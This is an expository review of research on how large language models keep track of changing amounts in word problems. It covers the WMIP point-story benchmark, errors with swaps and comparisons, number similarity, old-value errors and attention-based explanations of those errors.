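A model can find amounts, assign signs and add, and still get the count wrong when a story has many events. This error rarely shows up in ordinary word problems, because the best models now solve nearly all of them. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from the perspective of mathematics education, found that OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were almost perfect on problems that only require applying arithmetic operations to the given numbers. Many such problems contain only a few events, and a model that writes out its steps can record the amounts in its own text.

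Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, made the task harder in both respects. Their stories have up to 100 events, and their main test leaves almost no room for written steps. (The name stands for "working-memory-inspired programmable probe", but this probe is a set of test questions, not a classifier trained on a model's vectors.)

### Stories about points

A program generates the stories. Three people start with between 5 and 20 points each. The story then lists some events in order and ends with a question about one person's final total. An event is a gain of 1 to 10 points, a loss of 1 to 5, or a transfer of 1 to 3. Nobody can lose or give away their last point.

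In one story, Leo has 15 points, James has 18 and Carol has 15. Carol gives Leo 2, then Leo loses 2 and later 3 more. The program calculates Leo's final amount with the signed sum from the first section: 15 + 2 − 2 − 3 = 12.

The program discards a story if no event affects the person in the question, or if that person ends up with the same amount as at the start. Otherwise a model could get the answer right by copying the starting amount. In a separate set of stories, neighbouring events cancel out, so the starting amount is always the right answer. The models got 65% of these right, about twice their score on the main set.

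The prompt ends with an instruction to respond with only the final number, and the response is limited to 16 tokens. It counts as correct if it contains exactly one integer and that integer is right. The whole story stays in the model's input, and attention heads can return to any part of it, although the prompt includes a statement that the model cannot refer back to the starting amounts after reading them once. The test therefore measures something different from a person's memory for a story they have heard.

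Hou and colleagues tested 18 models. Ten were models they could run themselves, with 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The other eight were available through online services and included GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models. None used a reasoning mode. All 18 came out in 2024 or 2025, so their scores are not the limit of what models could do in late 2026.

### From three events to a hundred

The main set has 60 stories with three, five or seven events. For comparison, the models also answered 90 questions with a single change, such as one gain. They got 84.9% of these right but only 31.7% of the main set, and every model did worse on the main set. The table shows the number of correct answers for some of them:

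| Model | One change (of 90) | 3–7 events (of 60) | 10–100 events (of 140) | 3–7 events, with written steps (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90 | 56 | 21 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 49 | 20 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90 | 39 | 9 | 60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90 | 31 | 5 | 60 |
| Falcon3-10B | 89 | 20 | 6 | 60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87 | 11 | 8 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| All 18 models | 84.9% | 31.7% | 4.4% | 88.0% |

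Accuracy fell from 44.4% with three events to 0.8% with 100. In stories with 50 or more events, no model got more than 2 of 20 right. Of the 360 answers to the longest stories, 329 had the right format, a single integer, but 326 of those were wrong. Even GPT-5.2, which made only four mistakes on the main set, got 15% of the longer stories right.

These figures count everybody's events, but only some of them concern the person in the question. In the main set, accuracy depended heavily on how many did:

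| Events that change the queried person's amount | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 32.2% |
| 3 | 21.5% |
| 4 or more | 18.2% |

The accuracy in the first row is surprisingly low, because a story with one relevant event requires only one addition or subtraction, and the models got 84.9% of the single-change questions right. Part of the gap comes from responses that hit the token limit. The rest suggests that models also make errors when finding the right starting amount and the right event among those of three people. Each additional event lowers accuracy further, as we would expect if a model needs all the relevant events and sometimes misses one. The comparison is not exact, because the stories in each row also differ in other ways.

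Accuracy also depends on the kind of event. Hou and colleagues wrote stories that directly assign a colour, a location or a status to someone, and the models got 90.0% of them right. A model needs only the latest assignment to answer these, whereas it needs every gain and loss to track a count. The answers to the assignment questions are words, which may also make them easier. Accuracy was only 34.1% on another set, about meeting counts that rise or fall by one at a time, so the size of the numbers is unlikely to be the main difficulty.

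### Truncated answers and wrong answers

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none of the main stories right, fewer than a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. But all 60 of its responses hit the 16-token limit. When Hou and colleagues used the same prompt with a limit of 512 tokens and scored only the last number in each response, Sonnet got all 60 right. These longer responses contained several numbers, so Sonnet had evidently been writing out its working despite the instruction. Its original score of zero was therefore a failure to follow the format, not a measure of how well it tracks amounts when it answers directly.

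A small change in wording can make Sonnet answer directly. Hou and colleagues wrote another 30 stories in five styles. These stories contain no transfers, and in seven of them nothing happens to the person in the question. In the original style, Sonnet hit the limit every time and scored zero, while in a casual style it got 27 right and hit the limit three times. Claude Opus 4.5 is a milder case, with 14 of the main stories right and 45 that hit the limit. It got 52 right after Hou and colleagues changed the instructions to emphasize that the response should be only a number.

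GPT-4.1-mini made a different kind of error, giving answers in the right form but with the wrong amount. It got 24 stories wrong on the main set without ever hitting the limit, and 25 wrong with the higher limit.

Across all 18 models, 855 of the 1,080 responses to the main set contained exactly one integer, and 342 of these were correct. Excluding badly formatted responses therefore raises accuracy from 31.7% to 40%, still less than half the accuracy on single changes. Truncation makes some models look much worse than they are, but most of the models do track amounts incorrectly.

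It also makes the test less useful for ranking models. Hou and colleagues compared the scores with those on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures how well models use software tools. The rank correlation was 0.45 for the main set but 0.72 for single changes. When they left out the four models that hit the limit most often, the main set had a slightly higher correlation than single changes, but the difference was too uncertain to show that tracking amounts is what matters for using tools.

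### Amounts partway through a story

A model might do well on final amounts because it is good at combining everything in the text. To test this, Hou and colleagues also asked about earlier points in a story. Three events each add one point to a person's amount, or each subtract one, and events that affect other people are mixed in. A person who starts with 10 points, for example, could have 11, then 12, then 13. The researchers asked the models for the amount after each of these changes, in separate prompts.

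On average, models got the first amount right 53.3% of the time, the second 36.4% and the third 30.0%. Models that could only work out the end of the story should have done best on the third amount, so this suggests that the number of events to combine matters more than whether the question is about the end.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite, getting 12 of 20 questions right for the first amount, 16 for the second and 19 for the third. It may tend to include events that happen after the point the question asks about. GPT-5.2 got 59 of the 60 questions right, so a model can answer both kinds of question directly, at least for short stories.

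The wrong answers are hard to interpret. When the question was about the second amount, 47 answers gave the first and 19 gave the third. Because the amounts are only one point apart, a model that answers 11 instead of 12 may have retrieved an earlier amount, missed an event or made a small calculation error. Larger and unequal changes would distinguish these explanations. Even a correct answer would not show when the model combined the events.

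### When nothing has happened to the person

In another test, the models had to give the final amounts held by one, two or four of twelve listed people. In half of the stories, two events changed the amount held by each person in the question. In the other half, Hou and colleagues kept the order and size of these events but redirected them to other people. The right answer was then the starting amount, so a model only had to retrieve it and detect that no event changed it.

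Many models could not do this. The nine models the researchers ran themselves for this test, which had up to 10 billion parameters, answered 180 such questions about one person. Only 95 responses contained exactly one integer, and 86 of those integers were wrong.

One possible explanation is failed binding, in which the models connected the name to another person's starting amount or applied an event to the wrong person. With twelve people in the list, the markers and positions described earlier could be hard to tell apart.

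The other explanation is failed compliance, meaning the models had the necessary information but did not follow the instruction. If a model starts an explanation and hits the limit, the only integer in its response may come from the first step rather than be its answer. A small model might also respond to any question after a list of events with a new number.

The same models' results for several people favour the second explanation:

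| People in the question | All amounts correct (of 180) | Falcon3-1B alone (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 63 | 18 |
| 4 | 55 | 9 |

The models did much better when they had to get two or four starting amounts right than when they had to get only one right. If they could not link names to starting amounts, they should have done worse. Much of the difference may come from the instructions, because only the one for several people asked for a list separated by commas. Hou and colleagues had first used that instruction for one person too, but Llama-3.2-3B then always gave several numbers.

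But the better results don't show that the models checked the events. Falcon3-1B got none of the 60 questions right when the amounts changed. When asked for a list, it probably copied the starting amounts, which is correct only if nothing has happened. The wrong answers to the questions about one person would be more informative. If they matched other people's starting amounts, the model would probably have failed to bind each amount to the right person. If they were off by the size of an event, it would have applied that event to the wrong person.

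Larger models had less trouble with unchanged amounts. GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Cohere's Command A got all 60 questions right. Llama-3.3-70B got all 20 right for one person, but only 4 of 20 when two events had changed that person's amount. It could evidently find the starting amount but usually failed to update it. This is the clearest case of failed tracking in the study, though some of the model's responses in this part of the test hit the token limit.

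### What written steps add

The 88.0% in the table at the start of this section comes from the same 60 stories, but with a limit of 512 tokens and an instruction to think step by step and put the answer on the last line. To see which of these changes helped, Hou and colleagues also tried the higher limit with the original prompt. The figures below all count the last number in a response:

| Token limit | Instruction | Correct (of 1,080) |
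|---|---|---|
| 16 | Only the number | 355 |
| 512 | Only the number | 550 |
| 512 | Write steps, then the answer | 950 |

Raising the limit alone added 195 correct answers, and 191 of these came from four models whose responses had often hit the old limit: the two Claude models discussed above, Falcon3-3B and Qwen3-4B. Models that already answered with a single number gained almost nothing. Instructing the models to write steps then added another 400 correct answers.

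When the models wrote out their steps, 12 of the 18 got every story right, and the three smallest models made 120 of the 130 mistakes. Most models can therefore follow three to seven events if they write down the amounts as they go. Hou and colleagues did not test written steps on the longer stories, where a model would have more chances to make a mistake.

A model's accuracy depends more on what it writes while reasoning than on how much it writes. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) compares kinds of written reasoning on stories in which a model has to track what different people believe. Models that wrote out the whole state after every step had an accuracy of 0.866. Models that narrated the story at almost the same length scored 0.438, lower than the 0.694 for models that wrote a few key sentences. Accuracy fell as models wrote out the state less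 often, until they did no better than without reasoning.

These stories were not about amounts, but the result fits the earlier finding that models reuse values they have written down. A model that writes "Leo has 17 points" can reuse that number later, while one that writes "Carol gives Leo 2 points" has only repeated the story and still has just as many numbers to combine.

### Swaps and movements along a line

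Some written solutions don't go through the events in order. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) places people on a line and changes their positions up to ten times. In one version, two people swap places, while in the other, one person moves a number of units left or right. The model must then say whether one person is to the left or right of another, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

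A person's position on the line behaves like an amount. Moving 5 units to the right adds 5, and moving 2 to the left subtracts 2. Rezaee and colleagues found that models did better with these movements than with swaps, even though swaps require no arithmetic. The table gives the accuracy after five events with three people, for questions whose answer had changed since the start:

| Model, asked to write its reasoning | Swaps | Movements |
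|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 86% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 64% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 100% |

Without being asked to reason, Llama 3 70B scored 62% on swaps and 96% on movements. However, these prompts did not prevent the models from writing out steps, and GPT-4o in particular often did, so the results don't show how well the models answer directly.

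The models' solutions explain the difference. In one story, A starts at position 1 and moves 7, 4, 5 and 2 units to the right, with other people's movements in between. Llama 3 70B first collected A's movements and calculated 1 + 7 = 8, 8 + 4 = 12, 12 + 5 = 17 and 17 + 2 = 19. It then did the same for B and for C. This is deferred aggregation in written form, and it works because movements can be added up separately for each person. (The model still gave the wrong answer. It calculated all three positions correctly, then reported where A stood relative to B instead of where B stood relative to A.)

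The same method fails for swaps. In another response, Mixtral tried to work out A's position by counting how often A had swapped with each of the others. But a swap moves A to wherever the other person is standing at that moment, so the model can't track A without tracking the others too.

Gifts should be closer in difficulty to movements than to swaps. A gift affects two people, as a swap does, but a solver can still add up each person's gains and losses separately. This is an inference, because Rezaee and colleagues did not test gifts and WMIP's stories mix transfers with gains and losses.

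*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), a newer test with actual amounts, also found that swaps are harder. It gave models long lists of operations on piles of coins. Most operations added a coin to a pile or removed one, and 10% swapped two piles. Raising the share of swaps to 90% cut the scores of four open models by as much as half on the shorter lists. On lists of 128,000 tokens, the models scored around 60% with either share of swaps, which was lower than they would have scored by repeating the starting amounts.

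### Gifts are easier than comparisons

Wording can make a difference even when the calculation stays the same. In *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024) used the MathWorld graphs described in the first section to generate pairs of problems with identical arithmetic. In a transfer problem, Alice has 5 apples and gives Bob 3, and the question is how many Alice has left. In the matching comparison problem, Alice has 5 apples and Bob has 3 fewer than Alice, and the question is how many Bob has. Both require 5 − 3, but children find comparisons harder.

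So did most of the models. Opedal and colleagues tested 500 pairs, with one to five transfers or comparisons in each problem:

| Model | Direct: transfer | Direct: comparison | Written steps: transfer | Written steps: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 25.4% | 18.2% | 79.4% | 48.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.0% | 20.4% | 49.8% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 28.0% | 21.8% | 83.4% | 52.0% |
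| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 42.6% | 28.0% | 98.2% | 83.8% |

Of the eight models, only Mistral 7B, which had no instruction tuning, did clearly better on comparisons, and only with written steps. All eight are now old, so the percentages are of historical interest, but comparing the two kinds of problem is still useful because each pair uses the same numbers and operations.

The structure of the stories may explain part of the gap. The transfer problems follow one person throughout, so a solver can add up that person's gains and losses. In the comparison problems, each sentence introduces a new person and compares them with the previous one. To find the fourth person's amount, a solver has to work out the second and third person's amounts, neither of which appears in the text.

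Another part may come from misleading words. "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob" means the same as "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice", but if the question is about Bob, "more" suggests addition when the solver has to subtract. The comparison problems used both forms at random. In a separate test that changed only this sentence, when the models wrote out their steps, the misleading form lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 28.6% for Llama 2 13B Chat and from 85.4% to 71.6% for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The differences were much smaller when the models answered directly, partly because they did poorly on both forms.

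Writing out the steps raised accuracy overall but often widened the gap between the two wordings. The steps help a model track amounts and calculate with them, but if the model has misread who has more, it can carry out every step correctly and still get the wrong amount.

### Models from 2026

No published study seems to have run the WMIP stories on the strongest models of late 2026, with or without reasoning. The available results for newer models come from tests of other kinds of state or from much longer texts.

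*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tests Jev, a model that answers directly by choosing between given options in a single pass. Jev had to work out a user's current projects from a log of updates. It answered correctly whenever the question concerned a single event in the log. When the answer depended on all the updates, it began to make mistakes with only two updates, and with 16 its accuracy was between 53% and 80%. Like Llama-3.3-70B, Jev could find the information it needed, but it did not reliably combine the updates.

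Yen and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at medium reasoning effort and told them not to solve the tasks with code. In one task, each problem describes 100 tables with five piles of coins each, and the models have to report three of the 500 amounts. On inputs of 512,000 tokens, the models often did no better than simple baselines on this task and two similar ones. The baseline for the coin task was to repeat the starting amounts. The same models had almost no trouble finding single facts in texts of that length.

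These results show that reasoning does not remove the limit on how many events a model can follow. They don't suggest that such models would get a few gifts wrong, because the inputs are thousands of times longer than a story about Alice and Bob. In *When Context Changes* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol also failed most of the time on long logs of operations, even with high reasoning effort.

When Yen and colleagues gave open models more tokens to think with, scores sometimes improved between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens but then levelled off. Many models worked through the operations one at a time and ran out of tokens before they reached an answer. Writing down every state is impractical in a log that long. A model would have to pick out the few entities in the question and add up only their changes, as Llama 3 70B did with the movements. Swaps make this harder, because a pile's coins may have come from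 a different pile.

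## Errors when several entities hold similar amounts

A model's wrong answer can show what kind of mistake it made. If a model says that Bob has 24 apples when 24 is Carol's amount, it probably used the wrong person's amount. Similar amounts weaken this evidence, because different mistakes can lead to the same number, or even to the right one. Similar amounts might also cause mistakes, if models confuse 7 and 8 more easily than 7 and 70. The first effect follows from simple arithmetic, but there is much less evidence for the second.

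### Four sources of a wrong number

A model that gets Bob's apples wrong may have used another person's amount, reported an old value (an amount Bob had earlier and no longer has), added where it should subtract, or made a slip in the calculation. Suppose Alice gives Bob some apples, Bob then gives Carol some, and the question is how many Bob has. The table shows what each mistake produces with two sets of numbers:

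| | Amounts far apart | Amounts close together |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob and Carol start with | 88, 42 and 24 | 9, 7 and 8 |
| Alice gives Bob, then Bob gives Carol | 17, then 6 | 2, then 1 |
| Right answer | 53 | 8 |
| Reports Alice's or Carol's starting amount | 88 or 24 | 9 or 8 |
| Reports Alice's or Carol's final amount | 71 or 30 | 7 or 9 |
| Starts from Alice's or Carol's amount, then applies Bob's changes | 99 or 35 | 10 or 9 |
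| Reports Bob's starting amount | 42 | 7 |
| Reports Bob's amount after the first gift | 59 | 9 |
| Wrong sign for the first gift | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong sign for the second gift | 65 | 10 |
| Calculation off by one | 52 or 54 | 7 or 9 |

Each answer matches one row in the first version, but an answer of 9 matches five rows in the second. The right answer, 8, is also Carol's starting amount, which could hide a mistake, as Alice's 7 does in the apple story.

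Even in the first version, an answer of 59 is ambiguous. The model may have retrieved an old value, or it may have collected the numbers for Bob and missed the second gift. An answer of 36 would help to separate these explanations, because it results from leaving out only the first gift and Bob never has 36 apples. A model that answers 36 about as often as 59 is probably missing events.

The results on same-named objects in two boxes suggest that a model could also apply a change to Bob that happens to someone else. Testing for this requires an event that doesn't involve him. If Carol then loses 13 apples, a model that subtracts them from Bob's count will answer 40, which appears nowhere else in the first column.

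Hou and colleagues have released their stories and the models' responses, so researchers could sort existing errors in this way. On the main set of stories about points, 513 wrong responses contain exactly one integer. But many of them would fit several explanations, because the starting amounts are all between 5 and 20 and the gains, losses and transfers are small.

### When two people start with the same amount

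In the example from Hou and colleagues' paper, described in the previous section, Leo and Carol both start with 15 points. A model that mistakenly starts from Carol's amount and applies Leo's changes will still reach the right answer, 12, and nothing in its response will reveal the mistake.

Some wrong answers to this story are hard to interpret too. Leo's amount goes from 15 to 17, back to 15 and then to 12. A wrong answer of 15 may be his starting amount, his amount after the second event, Carol's starting amount, or the result of subtracting 3 from James's 18.

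We can estimate how often starting amounts coincide. There are 16 whole numbers from 5 to 20. If the program that generates the stories draws the three amounts independently and each number is equally likely, the probability that all three differ is

(15/16) × (14/16) = 210/256, or about 82%.

At least two people therefore share a starting amount in about 18% of stories. This matters only if one of them is the person in the question, which happens in 1 − (15/16)² = 31/256, or about 12%, of stories. We expect about 7 such stories among the 60 in the main set on these assumptions.

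Equal starting amounts have only a small effect on an overall score. A model that applies the right changes but picks one of the three starting amounts at random would pick the right person's amount a third of the time. When it picks someone else's, there is still a 1 in 16 chance that the number is the same, so it would score 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/16) = 37.5% instead of 33.3%. But in a story where Leo and someone else start with the same amount, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model bound the right amount to Leo.

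Coincidences become more common with more people. With five people and the same range, the chance that at least two share an amount is 50%. Test designers can avoid this by requiring different starting amounts, spaced far enough apart that the events can't change one starting amount into another.

### What makes two numbers similar

For a language model, two numbers can be similar because they share digits, as well as because they are close in size. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate from 0 to 1 the similarity of every pair of whole numbers between 0 and 999.

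They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. The first depends on the ratio of the numbers. For numbers above zero, it is almost exactly

distance in size = 1 − smaller number / larger number.

On this measure, 87 and 88 are closer than 7 and 8, although both pairs differ by one. The second measure, edit distance, is the smallest number of digits someone would have to change, add or delete to turn one number into the other. The two measures can disagree:

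| Pair | Distance in size | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 19 and 20 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 12 and 72 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 7 and 70 | 0.90 | 1 |

On average, distance in size alone explained 61% of the variation in the models' ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. The separate figures add up to more than the combined one because numbers of similar size often share digits. When the prompt marked the numbers as integers, edit distance still explained about 16%.

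This affects practical choices. Marjieh and colleagues asked the models to choose between test tubes containing a chemical at 685 and 791 parts per million when the desired concentration was 785. The right choice is 791 because it is closer to the target, but 685 shares more digits with it. On three-digit problems like this one, Llama-3.1-8b chose the wrong tube 37% of the time, Llama-3.1-70b 11% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the error rates of the two Llama models rose to 47% and 19%.

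If models do mix up amounts because they are similar, they might confuse Bob's 42 apples with someone else's 43, which is close in value, or 92, which has the same last digit. But the study had models compare numbers that belonged to no one, so it did not test whether they can track who has which amount. The models date from 2024, and none of them reason before answering.

### Interference between magnitudes

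Similar amounts could cause errors if a model represents everyone's numbers in the same few directions of its vectors. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) found this kind of overlap for facts that models remember from training, in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*. They used four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

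Researchers asked language models questions such as "What is the population of San Diego?" and trained a linear probe for each kind of number. Each probe finds a small set of directions in the model's activations that predict, for example, the populations of many places. The researchers then used the probes to predict other kinds of number, such as areas with the population probe and the years people started work with the birth-year probe.

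Some of these predictions should succeed because the facts themselves are correlated, since people born later also start work later. But that doesn't explain all of the overlap. The probe for the year someone started work predicted birth years better than the probe trained on birth years did, and some correlations inside the models were stronger than those between the real numbers.

The interference was uneven in Llama 3.1 8B. The directions for population carried a lot of information about population and little about area, while the directions for area carried less information about area and more about population. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models store well-known facts more strongly, and that less familiar facts get mixed up with them.

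A second experiment tested whether irrelevant numbers in the prompt influence the answer. For instance, the researchers gave the model the areas of several other places before asking for the area of Sapporo. The answers moved towards the average of these examples, even after the researchers accounted for the correct answer. The effect grew with the number of examples and was stronger in smaller models. With eight examples, the probes detected a similar shift in the models' vectors, but less of this shift appeared in the answers of larger models.

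If the same thing happened in a story, Alice's 88 apples might make the model's answer about Bob slightly too high, such as 56, which fits none of the mistakes in the first table. A binding error, where the model confuses Bob with Alice, gives 88, 71 or 99 instead.

There is good reason to expect less of this in stories, though. A model that barely remembers the area of Sapporo can reasonably use the areas of other places to guess a plausible one, but a story states how many apples Bob has at the start, so the model doesn't need to guess. Takagi and colleagues tested only remembered facts, not arithmetic, and they did not find one set of directions that represents numbers of every kind.

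Binding markers don't depend on the size of the numbers, which is another reason to be cautious about attributing errors to similar amounts. If similar amounts do cause errors, the confusion should arise after retrieval, when the model works with the numbers.

### The right owner, but an old value

The most detailed evidence on the sources of errors comes from tasks in which a text keeps replacing a value. *When Context Changes* introduced a benchmark for such tasks, Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM). In the simplest task, the text assigns a series of whole numbers to one variable, with unrelated lines in between, and the model has to give the latest number.

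Qwen2.5-7B got every text right in which the variable had only one value. Old values made the task much harder, especially in longer texts:

| Old values | Accuracy in 20 lines | Accuracy in 80 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 70% |
| 8 | 51% | 38% |

Of the model's 333 wrong answers across all conditions, 331 were old values of the right variable. The other two were numbers from elsewhere in the text. When the variable had two old values, every error was the more recent one. With eight, the most recent old value accounted for 44% of such errors, far more than the 12.5% expected from random choice among them. The model hardly ever confused variables in a control task where the text updated several of them in parallel.

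In a word problem about apples, the equivalent would be a model that seems to identify the right person and get only the time wrong. But the pattern changes with the text. *When Context Changes* also used 1,200 conversations in which someone revises their preferences for music, meals and ways of learning. In these, Qwen2.5-7B gave 589 old values and 76 values that belonged to another preference.

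The errors depended heavily on what the user had mentioned shortly before the question. If the user mentioned an old preference again, 76% to 95% of the answers gave the old value. Part of this effect came from ambiguous wording, since a person who is "still thinking about" vegan food may have changed their mind again. When the user said clearly that the earlier choice no longer applied, the share of old values fell from 85% to 26%. If the user had instead just changed a different preference, the two kinds of error were equally common, at about 16% each.

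GPT-4o, a stronger model, made a different kind of mistake. In a test with clearer wording, it gave 31 wrong answers in 1,200 responses, and all 31 belonged to the wrong preference. Old values are also less common among errors in other benchmarks. In Kim and Schuster's box task, only 26% of the wrong answers exactly matched an earlier state of the right box.

The answer format can also affect which errors a model makes. On a separate benchmark about changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate whether it wrote its own answer or chose from a list. But 82% of its errors were old values when it wrote its own answer, compared with 29% when it chose from a list. Multiple-choice questions could therefore give a misleading picture of why a model fails.

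### Hundreds of replacements

Wang and Sun (2025) tested what happens when values change many more times in *Unable to Forget*. Their texts gave each of 46 categories between 3 and 400 values, with the updates in random order. For example, a text might include "tools: plunger" and later "tools: hammer". The model had to report the last value for each category.

Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models, but the length of text a model could accept made no significant difference.

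The source of the models' wrong answers changed as the number of updates increased. With few updates, models tended to give a value from just before the latest update, as Qwen did in the CICM task. With more, they gave much older values. With the most updates, many answers were words that had never appeared in the text, while others came from the first few updates. Errors on short texts may therefore not represent errors on long ones.

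Wang and Sun also kept the text the same length and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories, but its accuracy fell below 5% with all 46, so text length alone can't explain the decline. Instructions to ignore or forget the earlier values hardly helped.

However, this task can't show much about confusion between owners. A model can tell from the meaning of "hammer" that it belongs with tools and not landforms, but in a story about apples, nothing about the number 42 suggests that it belongs to Bob.

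### The current value is still readable

A model that gives an old value may have lost the current one, or it may still encode both and output the wrong one. *When Context Changes* used a linear probe to distinguish these cases. The probe read the last layer's vector at the point where the model answers and predicted the current preference from 21 possible values. In conversations where the model gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on shuffled labels assigned it 3% to 6%.

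After adjusting for text length, the researchers found that these figures were about 7 points lower than for correct answers. The current value was therefore slightly harder to read when the model answered incorrectly, but it was usually still present. As with other probes, this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

The researchers attribute the errors to what they call attention drift, in which attention gives old values priority over the current one. For each head, they calculated

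share of attention on old values = attention on old values / (attention on old values + attention on the current value).

In Qwen, this share was 19 points higher for old-value errors than for correct answers. In Llama, the difference was 1 point and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so this measure explains the errors only in Qwen.

Patching gave stronger evidence for Qwen. For each of 120 failed texts from the simple number task, the researchers wrote a matching text in which the earlier numbers belonged to other variables, and which the model got right. They copied parts of the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the scores moved towards the right answer. Replacing the keys of the old values closed 49% of the score gap between the two runs on average, but replacing the key of the current value made the result worse. The model seems to go wrong because the old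 values still match the question too well.

In Pythia-160M, a very small model, later text can bring the problem back. When the researchers repaired the key of the current value and asked the question immediately, they corrected 93% of the errors. When the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came before the question, the same repair corrected only 9%.

### Four old values against one

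The paper also offers a mathematical explanation based on a transformer with one layer. It assumes that the model copies each value with a probability equal to the attention on it. Suppose a variable has had five values, four of them old. If the current value gets r times as much attention as each old one, its probability is

P(current) = r / (r + 4).

With k old values, k replaces the 4. The current value's share shrinks as old values accumulate, although nothing about the current value itself has changed:

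| Attention on the current value, compared with each old one | 1 old value | 4 old values | 8 old values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| Twice as much | 67% | 33% | 20% |
| 4 times as much | 80% | 50% | 33% |
| 36 times as much | 97% | 90% | 82% |

To be right 90% of the time, the model would need a ratio of 9 with one old value but 36 with four.

The argument is incomplete because the models in most of these tests always chose the most likely answer, so an old value had to outweigh the current one by itself to be chosen. If the current value gets twice as much attention as each of four old ones, it gets 33% and each old value gets 17%. The model would still choose the current value, even though the old ones get 67% between them.

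More old values could also make it more likely that one of them scores higher than the current value, because scores vary with the wording and position of each assignment. If each of four old values had an independent 10% chance of outscoring the current one, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of texts.

A more recent value doesn't always get a higher score. Many transformers represent distance by rotating the query and key vectors, which can make the match between them rise and fall as distance grows. *When Context Changes* gives a simplified example where the pattern repeats every 10 positions. If the current value is 1 position away from the question and the old one is 5 away, the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the current value. If both are 5 positions further away, the odds reverse. Real models combine many such patterns, and they can also learn to favour recent values in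 other ways.

The explanation assumes that all the values are different, but amounts can repeat, and equal amounts could cause errors as well as hide them. Suppose a text gives Leo's amount as 15, then 17, then 15 and finally 12. If the model gave the current 12 twice as much attention as each earlier amount, 12 would have a probability of 2/5. The two 15s would also add up to 2/5, so the model could just as easily answer 15. This example extends the paper's formula, which nobody seems to have tested on amounts.

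### Redirecting attention

If attention to old values causes the errors, shifting it to the current value should correct them. The researchers added a number β to the attention scores of the current value in selected heads and subtracted β from those of the old values. This multiplies the odds in favour of the current value by e^(2β). In the example where four old values leave the current one with 33% of the attention, setting β to 1 would raise its share to 79%.

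In the most successful version, the size of the change depended on how much correction each text needed. The table compares it with a reminder that stated the current value just before the question:

| Model | Original accuracy | With redirected attention | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 93% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
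| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |

The models kept at least 98% of their originally correct answers. Shifting attention to random positions made almost no difference, and reversing the change lowered accuracy. A simpler version with a fixed β was less reliable and corrected only 13 of 491 old-value errors in Qwen2.5-14B.

This isn't yet a practical remedy, because a separate program has to find the current value first, and that program could answer the question itself. The result is useful mainly as evidence that attention can control which value the models use.

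### Long logs and misleading labels

Newer reasoning models do much better when a new value simply replaces an old one. When a text contained 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 cases, even with a sentence of reasoning, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36 right. The newer models had far more room to reason, so these results don't isolate the difference between models.

Language models still have difficulty with logs in which each change depends on the previous ones. In one test, 16 slots each hold a parcel or a file, and 2,048 operations move the contents of two to four slots in a cycle. Aborted operations and trial runs don't count. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Nine of Opus's responses reached the output limit of 128,000 tokens without an answer. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the final state.

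All 13 of Opus's completed wrong answers named an item that had been in the correct slot earlier. Classifying them as old-value errors tells us little, though, because even a random wrong answer would probably qualify. There are only 16 items, and each slot's contents change many times over such a long log, so nearly every item will have been in nearly every slot.

One of Opus's published answers points to a different cause. The model traced a slot's contents backwards and got the 210 most recent moves right, but then misread one cycle and followed the wrong slot from there. This mistake in its written work was closer to an arithmetic slip than to retrieving an old value.

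A story with few people and small numbers has the same weakness. If Bob has had 5, 6, 7 and 8 apples at various times, most plausible wrong answers will match one of his earlier amounts.

### When nobody writes down the new amount

In the replacement tasks, the current value is always in the text, and the model has to distinguish it from the old ones. In the apple story, Bob's new amount isn't in the text unless the model writes it down, so the model has no current value to attend to.

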